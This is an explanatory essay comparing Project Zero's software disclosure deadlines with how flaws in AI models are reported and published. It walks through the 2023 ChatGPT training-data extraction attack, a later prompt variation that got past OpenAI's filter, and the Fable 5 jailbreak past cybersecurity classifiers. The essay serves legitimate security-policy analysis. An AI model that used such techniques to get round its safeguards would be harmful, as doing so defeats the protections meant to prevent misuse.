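# Should fixed disclosure deadlines like Project Zero's apply to flaws in AI models?

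## How Project Zero's deadline works and why it exists

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something its maker never intended, such as read another person's messages or take over their phone. The maker, or vendor, often learns of the flaw from an outsider, called the finder, who has to decide whom to tell and when. Many security researchers practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately first and publishing later. The period in between, when the flaw is kept from the public, is the embargo. Some companies also run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, usually under set rules.

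A disclosure deadline is the date on which the embargo on a flaw's details ends. The finder sets it when reporting the flaw, and publishes the details on that date whether or not a fix exists. The best-known example comes from Project Zero, a Google team that has searched for serious vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products since 2014.

Flaws in AI models differ from ordinary software bugs. A model flaw is behaviour that the model's developer, the company that built it, does not intend or permit. For example, a model may leak passages of the text it learned from, or a user may find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add a classifier, a separate AI system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. A universal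 jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Often, developers can make a jailbreak harder to use but can't remove the weakness behind it. Whether a fixed publication date makes sense for such a flaw depends on why it makes sense for ordinary bugs.

### Why the team gave up open-ended embargoes

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers spent more than a decade reporting bugs to vendors, mostly without a disclosure deadline. The vendor decided when to publish, on the theory that publishing any earlier would needlessly expose users to attack. Project Zero (2019), in a policy FAQ revised as late as July 2025, was dissatisfied with the results because many fixes took over six months to reach users and some reports never led to a fix.

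Slow fixes do harm mainly because of rediscovery, in which a second party, possibly an attacker, independently finds a flaw that is still under embargo. Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, described regular "bug collisions", in which the team found a vulnerability that a real attacker had already found and exploited. Project Zero acknowledges that nobody can measure the rate well, since attackers do not announce what they know, but it judged that collisions happen often enough to plan for. In those cases the attacker already knows about the bug, while the embargo hides it from users, who might otherwise protect themselves.

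A deadline prevents the vendor from extending the embargo by doing nothing. The vendor can still get help, and Project Zero often suggests a patch itself.

### The "90+30" rule

From 2021 until November 2026, the team followed a rule it called "90+30". A vendor had 90 days from the report to release a patch. If it did, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. In the examples from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero published the details that day.

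A vendor could ask for a grace period if it could commit to shipping a patch within 14 days after the deadline, and Project Zero then published the details on day 120. The team added the grace period after some awkward cases, including one in which a vendor's regular monthly update was due two days after the deadline. For bugs that attackers were already exploiting, the deadline was seven days instead of 90, with a three-day grace period.

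Project Zero argued that publishing technical details after a fix mostly helps defenders, because attackers take patches apart to learn what was fixed, while defenders rarely have time to do so. Defenders can use a public report to test whether the fix is complete or to decide which updates to install first.

In July 2025 Willis announced a trial addition to the policy. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publicly name the vendor, the product and the date of the deadline, without giving technical details. The aim was to reduce a delay further up the supply chain. A chipmaker may have a fix ready long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on to users, and those phone makers may not know there is a fix to ask for.

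### The policy of 13 November 2026

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, replaced the earlier rules with a simpler one named "Full X", under which Project Zero publishes a vulnerability X days after reporting it. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The new rule removes the grace period and the extra month for installing patches. The team will still track whether a bug has a fix and will say so if it does not, but this no longer affects the publication date.

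For a bug that the vendor fixes on day 40, the details appeared on day 70 under 90+30. They appear on day 90 under Full 90, and on day 30 under Full 30, ten days before the fix. The table also includes some slower cases.

| Vendor ships the fix on | 90+30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 40 | Day 70 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 85 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
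| Day 100 | Day 120, with grace period | Day 90, before the fix | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

The present stage is more lenient than the old 90+30 rule towards vendors that fix bugs quickly, because any bug fixed before day 60 now stays under embargo longer. The policy tightens mainly in the later stages.

*Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) traces all the reasons for the policy to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models help attackers find and exploit bugs faster, and they make it more likely that several people will find the same bug during an embargo. They also shorten the time an attacker needs to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Silvanovich now plans as if that time were zero, which removes the case for withholding details for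 a month after the patch. With these models, Project Zero finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

Much of that negotiation was about whether a bug was fixed. The team and the vendor often exchanged several messages before they agreed, and the question gets harder when the remedy is not a patch. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) describes some of these other remedies. The main one is the feature flag, a switch in a program that the vendor can flip from its own server. In 2019 Apple used one to turn off group calls in FaceTime after people discovered that callers could eavesdrop. The faulty code was still on every phone, but nobody could reach it. Under Full X, Project Zero can describe such a measure without ruling on whether it counts as a fix.

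Three exceptions remain:

- Bugs that attackers are already exploiting fall under a separate Google policy with a shorter timetable.
- If someone else has made the details public, Project Zero may publish its own.
- The vendor that received the report can ask for publication.

A bug's severity does not change the deadline. Silvanovich argues that a worse bug does more damage, but that attackers are no more or less likely to find it.

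Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. Their main objection was that an immediate change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that a harsh deadline would lead vendors to fix Project Zero's bugs before more serious ones reported by others, and that a vendor that could not meet the date might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over 14 months. It accepted that delaying publication still has some short-term benefit, though that benefit is shrinking.

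The vendors' worry has a technical basis. In urgent cases, according to Silvanovich, most of the time is spent testing and delivering the update rather than writing the patch. A poorly tested update can leave a phone unable to start or even to receive a corrected version, so vendors release updates gradually and watch for problems. Some users then put off restarting their devices. A shorter deadline does not remove any of these steps, although a vendor that has tested its feature flags in advance can avoid some of them.

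### How often vendors meet the date

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had recorded 2,131 vulnerabilities with a 90-day deadline and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% under the deadline. Vendors have done slightly better since February 2015, when the grace period became available. Of 1,927 bugs since then, they fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more within the grace period, and the team published the remaining 60 unfixed. Fixes also became faster, taking an average of 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier (Schoen, 2022).

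Those figures come from a 90-day deadline, and the coming deadlines are much shorter. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's public list included 57 reports from that year with a completed fix. Vendors had fixed 54 of them within 90 days, but only 36 within 60 days and 19 within 30. If Full 30 had been in force and vendors had taken just as long to fix bugs, the team would have published two thirds of these bugs before the fix. Vendors probably would have changed their schedules, though, since they plan around the deadline they have. Apple fixed eight of the bugs on a single day in October, which suggests that the timing depended more on its release schedule than on how hard each bug was to fix.

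The same list showed six unfixed bugs past their deadline. One was in a Samsung product, and the other five were in Google's own products, Android and Pixel phones.

### Whether deadlines make vendors faster

Project Zero credits its deadline for the improvement. The team compared bugs in one vendor's product over seven years and found that the vendor's responses had become 40% faster. Another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. The Zero Day Initiative, a bug-buying programme then run by Hewlett-Packard, also examined nine years of its own data. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that the programme found vendors had adapted to deadlines by patching sooner, and that it cut its own limit from 180 days to 120. Microsoft replied that faster is not always better.

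None of this shows what vendors would have done without a deadline. Software companies were getting better at security over the same years for other reasons. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors fixed its bugs first and delayed work on reports that had no deadline. For those vendors, part of the gain came only from changing the order of fixes.

Better evidence comes from outside Project Zero. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched bugs with and without public disclosure. Disclosure raised the chance that a vendor would release a patch for an unpatched bug at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. This is a large effect, but a deadline works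 mainly through the threat of publication, and the study tested only the effect of publication itself. Its data are also more than twenty years old.

A later analysis of the data is less clear. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted how long bugs from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched and found the opposite pattern, with publicly disclosed bugs lasting longer. One possible explanation is that finders tend to report the most dangerous bugs privately, and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that patches took on average 35% longer under private disclosure, about 90% longer for mild bugs but only 13% longer for severe ones. The blog's own output seems to contradict that conclusion. In the type of model it used, a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and the coefficient for private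 disclosure is positive. The blog either describes the variable the wrong way round or misreads the result, so its analysis is weak evidence for either side.

Economic theory gives a reason to expect deadlines to speed up fixes. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and a public body that chooses how long to keep the bug secret. In the model, the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, and the public body can improve the outcome by shortening the secrecy period so that the vendor patches sooner. On balance, disclosure seems likely to speed up fixes, but it is unknown how much a 90-day deadline does so, let alone a 30-day one.

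### Hardware, and bugs the vendor will not fix

By July 2025, Project Zero had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, and those 10 came from five episodes. The longest embargo was for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in the way processors run instructions ahead of time, which let one program read another's data. Project Zero published them 216 days after reporting them. Four more extensions were for bugs in Samsung's Exynos modems, which stayed under embargo for 136 to 174 days.

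Spectre and Meltdown are the closest examples in this record of a flaw that a maker can reduce but not remove. Nobody could rewire the processors already in people's computers, so vendors changed operating systems and other software to make the attacks harder, which sometimes slowed the computers down. Project Zero gave them extra time for this work but disclosed the flaws while the vulnerable chips were still in use.

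Project Zero has never written a separate rule for hardware. Its older policy applied the same deadline to hardware and software, on the view that fixing hardware quickly is difficult but not impossible. The 2026 policy keeps that approach but allows exceptions "on rare occasions", without defining what qualifies. Project Zero also asks every vendor to plan how it would respond if a serious bug suddenly became public, including with measures other than a patch, because an attacker may find the bug first.

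If a vendor told Project Zero that it would not issue a patch, the team made the report public immediately instead of waiting for the deadline. It marked the report "WontFix" and added its own assessment of the vendor's answer. The team reasoned that a bug the vendor will not treat as a security problem needs no secrecy. The rule also made vendors think before dismissing a report. It appeared under a question that covered both vendors that refuse to fix a bug and vendors that say they cannot, so the latter could also lose their embargo immediately.

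Project Zero appears to have dropped this rule. Silvanovich presents the three exceptions in the 2026 policy as the only ones, and a refusal to fix is not among them. As written, the policy now keeps such a bug under embargo until day 90 like any other, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication or the details become public some other way.

### What has to be true for a deadline to help

Project Zero's reasoning depends on four assumptions about vendors and attackers.

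The deadline assumes that the vendor can fix the flaw in time. The team defends publishing unfixed bugs partly by arguing that they are rare and that a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. With 60 cases in more than ten years, this was a fair defence. It would fail if most flaws reached their deadline without a fix, and judging by fix times from 2026, Full 30 could come close to that unless vendors speed up considerably.

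The argument for a deadline also depends on the vendor being slower without pressure. If a vendor is already working as fast as it can, a deadline makes publication earlier without speeding up the fix.

The deadline also assumes that nobody can count on a bug staying secret. If attackers had no chance of finding a bug during the embargo, a longer embargo would not harm users. AI has made this assumption more likely to hold, and the new policy relies heavily on it.

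The fourth assumption is that attackers gain little from a published report, because turning it into an attack takes much more work. Breaking into a modern phone or browser usually requires an exploit chain, which uses several vulnerabilities one after another, and Project Zero typically publishes only one of them. The team argued that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could have found a different bug to start from.

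AI has weakened that argument. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model built five working exploit chains across major platforms in laboratory tests. Silvanovich's announcement does not repeat the older claim that publishing an unfixed bug leaves attackers roughly where they were. That claim was always weaker for some design flaws and logic errors, which take very little extra work to exploit. Project Zero named these among the disclosed bugs that opportunistic attackers prefer to wait for.

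## Two disclosures of model flaws: ChatGPT in 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In 2023, a team from Google DeepMind and five universities gave OpenAI a 90-day deadline before publishing a way to make ChatGPT leak its training data. In 2026, the pressure on Anthropic came from the US government, whose response to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the company to take the model offline. Both developers blocked the reported technique, but the underlying weakness remained.

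### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models learn from huge collections of text and memorise some of it word for word. Developers then train a chatbot further to behave like a helpful assistant, which usually hides the memorised text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a prompt that undid this effect in GPT-3.5, the version of ChatGPT they tested. It made the model emit training data about 150 times as often as it normally did.

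With $200 of queries, the team extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. It confirmed they were genuine by matching them against nine terabytes of web text. The passages included poems, computer code and the contact details of dozens of people. The team also checked 15,000 of the model's outputs for personal information and found memorised examples in 16.9% of them. It estimated that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte of text.

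According to the team's own account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, one member noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another project. On 31 July the team realised that the output was training data. It sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The team called this a standard disclosure period, borrowing the timetable from software security. It thanked OpenAI for helping to mitigate the flaw and judged that it was now safe to publish.

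OpenAI's response included a filter that rejected prompts like the one in the paper. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, tested the filter for the file-storage company Dropbox. They write in one passage that it appeared after the original paper's publication and in another that it was in place by then. Within six weeks of the original paper, they found that a small variation on the prompt got past the filter. The variation extracted training data from both GPT-3.5 and the more advanced GPT-4.

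Dropbox reported the gap on 24 January 2024. OpenAI asked for a 90-day embargo, but by 29 January it had extended the filter to cover the new prompts, and it let Dropbox publish on 19 March, well before the 90 days were up.

The 2023 team had warned that this could happen. It distinguished an exploit, which is a particular attack, from the vulnerability that makes the attack possible. Here the exploit was the prompt, and the vulnerability was that the model had memorised its training data and could stop behaving like an assistant. A filter can stop one prompt, but the memorised text is still in the model, and a different prompt may bring it out. The team thought the vulnerability would be much harder to understand and repair than the exploit. A later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), described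 two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from models such as ChatGPT.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests.

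Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past these safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Press reports disagree about whom Amazon told first. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, and the matter escalated during a previously scheduled call that included Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports that Amazon went to the US Commerce Department before Anthropic. Amazon's spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

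On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026), the order arrived at about 5:20 p.m. in Washington and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The shutdown was complete by 10 p.m.

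The government and Anthropic describe that day differently. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, summarising reporting by Politico, gives the government's version, in which export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company, and officials felt that Amazon's findings proved there was a national security problem. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic says the company's chief executive spoke with officials after they had said they would impose the controls.

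Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and reported that all eight could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted.

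The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had worked with the company to analyse and approve the model.

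Only 22 days passed between the launch and the return. Even the 30-day deadline that Project Zero plans for 2028 would not have expired.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It argued that Amazon's technique got only requests of this kind past the classifiers and did not unlock the model's dangerous abilities. The government had no agreed standard for checking that argument.

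After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
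- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack the technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell when no other tool could would have been serious, but it would be CJS-0 now because every security scanner can detect the vulnerability. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, that jailbreak would presumably be CJS-0 too. But the rating depends on whose tests one trusts, which the scale does not specify.

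Anthropic can set the final level higher than the sum indicates, but not lower. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits something fundamental that will take a long time to patch, so no near-term mitigation exists. Project Zero's deadline would stay the same in such a case.

Publication also affects the score. A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is public. Publishing on a fixed date could therefore make a jailbreak more severe while the developer has no defence against it. This is a good reason to delay publishing the details of the worst jailbreaks. It could also give a developer an excuse to extend an embargo indefinitely, especially if the developer does the scoring.

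### Whether developers can fix jailbreaks

Researchers and developers disagree about how fixable jailbreaks are. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Barton-Cooper works at the research programme MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. They quote Google as saying that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but point out that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

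Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. It expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them expensive to produce and to detect them quickly.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are mostly right about individual techniques, since OpenAI blocked Dropbox's variation within five days and Anthropic had a classifier for Amazon's technique in less than three weeks. Google's view fits the underlying weakness better, because OpenAI's first filter worked as designed but a small change to the prompt defeated it.

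There is little evidence on how well safeguards hold up after an update. Anthropic's figure of over 99% is for the technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic gave no figure for variations on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a broader test by one of them, which combined simple, already public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The test did not compare the models before and after an update, but it suggests that knowing about individual techniques had not enabled the developers of those two models to block combinations of them.

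Each new block can also have a lasting drawback. Most software patches remove a mistake that nobody wanted, but a stricter classifier also refuses some legitimate work. Anthropic accepted such refusals for Fable 5 and said it would try to reduce them. A developer that added a block after every report could end up with a much less useful model, so it may reasonably decide not to block a minor jailbreak.

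Ninety days is therefore ample time to block a single technique, but it may be far too short to fix the underlying weakness, and it is not clear that 180 days would help. Apple's FaceTime switch cut off all access to the faulty code, whereas a filter on a language model blocks only one way of eliciting behaviour that the model is still capable of.

### Hosted and open-weight models

ChatGPT and Fable 5 are hosted models, meaning they run on servers that people reach over the internet. The developer can add a filter on those servers without waiting for anyone to install it, which avoids much of the delay that phone makers face. The extra 30 days that Project Zero used to allow for installing patches would serve no purpose here.

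A developer can also withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did within hours. Even if it has no other defence when a deadline arrives, it can stop people from using the published technique on its service. But companies that had built Fable 5 into their work and people using it to defend their own systems lost it without notice.

A change may not reach every hosted copy of a model at the same time, because other companies also run some models on their own cloud services. After the 2023 paper came out, a reporter for The Decoder could still trigger the flaw in the copy of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's cloud (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*). A finder may therefore have to test several services to learn whether a flaw is still open.

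Open-weight models are a much harder case. Their developers publish the models' parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour, so anyone can download and run them. A developer can release a safer version later but cannot recall the copies people already have. Anyone running a copy can also leave out any separate classifier or retrain the model to refuse less.

The 2023 team extracted training data from several models of this kind, including LLaMA and Mistral, and sent drafts of the paper to their creators. Even if the creators had fixed the problem in their next release, the old copies would have kept leaking training data. A deadline can still be useful, because publication warns the organisations that run these copies. Breitenbach and Wood advised them to build their own defences.

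They also reported that the attack on ChatGPT worked on many popular open models. The 2023 team had believed its attack was specific to GPT-3.5 because it had not worked on the other commercial models they tried. A finder who agrees on a disclosure date with one developer may therefore expose the models of other developers who had no warning.

### Pressure, secrecy and ready-made attacks

Neither case shows whether a deadline makes AI developers fix flaws faster. OpenAI had up to 90 days to deal with the first report, and its filter appeared around the time of publication, which might mean that it worked to the deadline. But it blocked Dropbox's variation in five days, when almost the whole embargo remained. The second fix was probably easier, since OpenAI only had to extend an existing filter. Anthropic had a much stronger incentive than a publication date, because its newest models were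 offline until it satisfied the government.

Some developers seem to need more pressure. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI. His report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A deadline would at least have given the company a reason to read the report, although publishing the full technique would have been dangerous.

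The case for expecting rediscovery is stronger. Several other researchers found the ChatGPT exploit in early August 2023, weeks before OpenAI received its report, although they did not realise that the output was training data. Dropbox had also published a related weakness that summer. The evidence for Fable 5 is thinner. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group of having already used Amazon's technique. The basis for that suspicion is unclear.

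Rediscovery matters less if jailbreaks are plentiful. An attacker who can choose from hundreds of them does not need the one under embargo, and publishing it would add little danger. A working jailbreak is much more valuable when a model has strong safeguards and jailbreaks are rare, so the developers with the best safeguards have the strongest case for keeping a technique secret while they work on a defence.

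The weakest assumption is that attackers gain little from a published report. Unlike a single bug from an exploit chain, a jailbreak prompt can be the whole attack, and anyone who can copy it can use it. In 2023, the published prompt and $200 were enough to start extracting personal information from ChatGPT. Blocking the prompt later does not erase the personal details or dangerous instructions an attacker has already saved.

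How much attackers gain also depends on what the model can do. If Anthropic's account is correct, publishing Amazon's technique would have given them almost nothing they could not get from weaker models. Publishing a universal jailbreak that produced useful help with biological weapons would give them much more.

Publishing a jailbreak also helps the public less than publishing an ordinary bug does. Someone who learns of an unfixed phone bug can turn off the affected feature or stop using the phone. The likely victims of a jailbreak may never have used the model, so they cannot protect themselves by changing a setting or switching products. They depend on the developer to improve its safeguards, or on a government to make it do so.

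## What AI developers' reporting rules say about publication

Someone who finds a jailbreak needs a way to report it to the developer. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for reporting channels at 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and searched company websites, bug-bounty platforms and a directory of security contacts.

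Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no apparent way to report a security flaw, not even an email address. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies. Companies that build models did better than the rest. Only 8% of them had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws or listed AI products that outsiders could test.

The figures for particular flaws come from far fewer policies. Eleven policies took a position on jailbreaks, and three (27%) accepted reports of them. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user. Fourteen policies took a position on these attacks, and ten (71%) accepted reports of them. The gap between the two shares is wide, but the exact percentages mean little, because if one more of the 11 policies had accepted jailbreak reports, the jailbreak share would have been 36%.

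Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons companies gave for rejecting any kind of AI flaw. The most common were that the flaw had no demonstrable impact (eight cases) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Companies said a flaw couldn't be patched in only two cases, including OpenAI's statement that such flaws cannot be "fixed directly". Google wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and also that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". The point about sessions is reasonable when someone has tricked a chatbot into swearing, but not when the jailbreak produces weapons instructions, because the victims would be outside the session.

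### Who may report a jailbreak, and when they may publish

The survey covers policies up to August 2025, and the largest developers have since changed theirs. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection if the attack works at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks and refers people who find them to private campaigns.

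The main private campaign is about biological weapons. In July, OpenAI (2026) made it permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Finders must apply, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the previous round, the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

Anthropic runs a similar bounty for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants may not reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent. They add that neither company's agreement clearly lets a finder warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

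Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently. After Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for them on HackerOne, a platform that handles bug reports for many companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak there without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The programme pays nothing and covers only Fable 5.

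Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. They tried the feedback tools that Google offers instead. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but cannot explain the technique that produced it. Google does not promise to act on the feedback.

| Route | Who may report | Fixed publication date | Who controls publication | May the finder tell other developers? |
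|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | No | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | No | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | No | Finder and Anthropic agree on timing | Yes |
| Google's feedback tools | Any user | No | No agreed terms | No agreed terms |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No | No agreed terms | No agreed terms |
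| Meta | No programme for jailbreaks | No | No agreed terms | No agreed terms |

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) invites anyone to report jailbreaks by email and encourages finders to send separate reports to other affected AI companies. A May 2025 update to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) also invited reports of universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they argue that a finder outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak.

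Someone who uses the email address has a less certain legal position. Anthropic promises not to sue finders who follow its policy in good faith, but the policy covers ordinary vulnerabilities and excludes adversarial testing of models. A finder who had to break the usage rules to discover a jailbreak could reasonably worry that the promise does not apply.

### The report that SpaceXAI did not answer

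In its bounty rules, SpaceXAI tells people to report model issues to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report went to that address and received only an automated reply.

A disclosure deadline is meant to end this kind of silence. At the deadline, the finder could announce that the jailbreak exists without publishing the prompt, which would be much safer if the jailbreak produces instructions for chemical weapons.

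Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may encourage silence, because a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that SpaceXAI stayed silent for this reason, and an understaffed safety team would produce the same result.

### Why developers want confidentiality

Anthropic says it controls the timing of publication to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others. OpenAI gives no reason for the non-disclosure agreement in its announcement of its biology bounty, but a successful entry is a working method for getting answers about biological weapons, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that publishing such a method before the developer has blocked it could cause serious harm.

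There is also a case for keeping a technique secret after the developer has blocked it. A small change to the prompt may make it work again, as Dropbox found with ChatGPT, and the original prompt may still work on another company's model. However, the risk to the other model also makes it more important to tell that company.

Confidentiality is harder to justify for everything else that passes between finder and developer. If a finder cannot reveal the correspondence, the public cannot learn how long the developer took to respond or whether it disputed the flaw's severity. Attackers would gain very little from either fact. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements protect developers' reputations more than the public, and the terms covering correspondence support that view.

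Strict terms can also discourage people from reporting flaws. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it, perhaps without being paid. Many jailbreakers instead publish on social media without warning the developer. Anthropic has written that without well-paid, legitimate channels, a malicious person who finds a jailbreak may have an incentive to sell it on the black market.

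### The rules developers follow as finders

AI developers now also find large numbers of bugs in other companies' software, and Anthropic sets deadlines for disclosing the ones it finds. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will aim to share details publicly 30 days after reporting a high-severity or critical bug and 45 days after reporting any other. If a patch comes out sooner, it will share the details then. These periods apply to bugs it reports from 1 January 2027 and replace a 90-day deadline.

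Anthropic's rules are more flexible than Project Zero's Full X. Anthropic may give a vendor that is making progress another 14 days, and it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. For bugs that attackers are already exploiting, it aims for seven days. If a vendor does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator and will still publish when the period ends. Under these rules, SpaceXAI's silence would not have extended the embargo.

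Like Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) attributes the change to AI. Anthropic says it is already seeing more rediscovery and no longer believes a bug will stay private for 90 days. It adds that models can now help vendors write fixes.

Anthropic has not always kept to its own deadline. By November 2026, some of the serious bugs it had reported were still unpublished after more than 90 days, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

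OpenAI has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same progress in AI. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines "open-ended by default" because the company expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that may take longer to fix properly. OpenAI also declines to commit to strict publication dates in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent.

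OpenAI sets no disclosure deadline for others either, so it is more consistent than Anthropic. But it may publish without a vendor's consent, a freedom its own bounty participants give up. It can do so if the vendor is unresponsive, has not acted diligently or is unlikely to act, or if the public interest requires it. It may also report a bug to government agencies without the vendor's agreement, and it generally does not take part in other companies' bug bounties.

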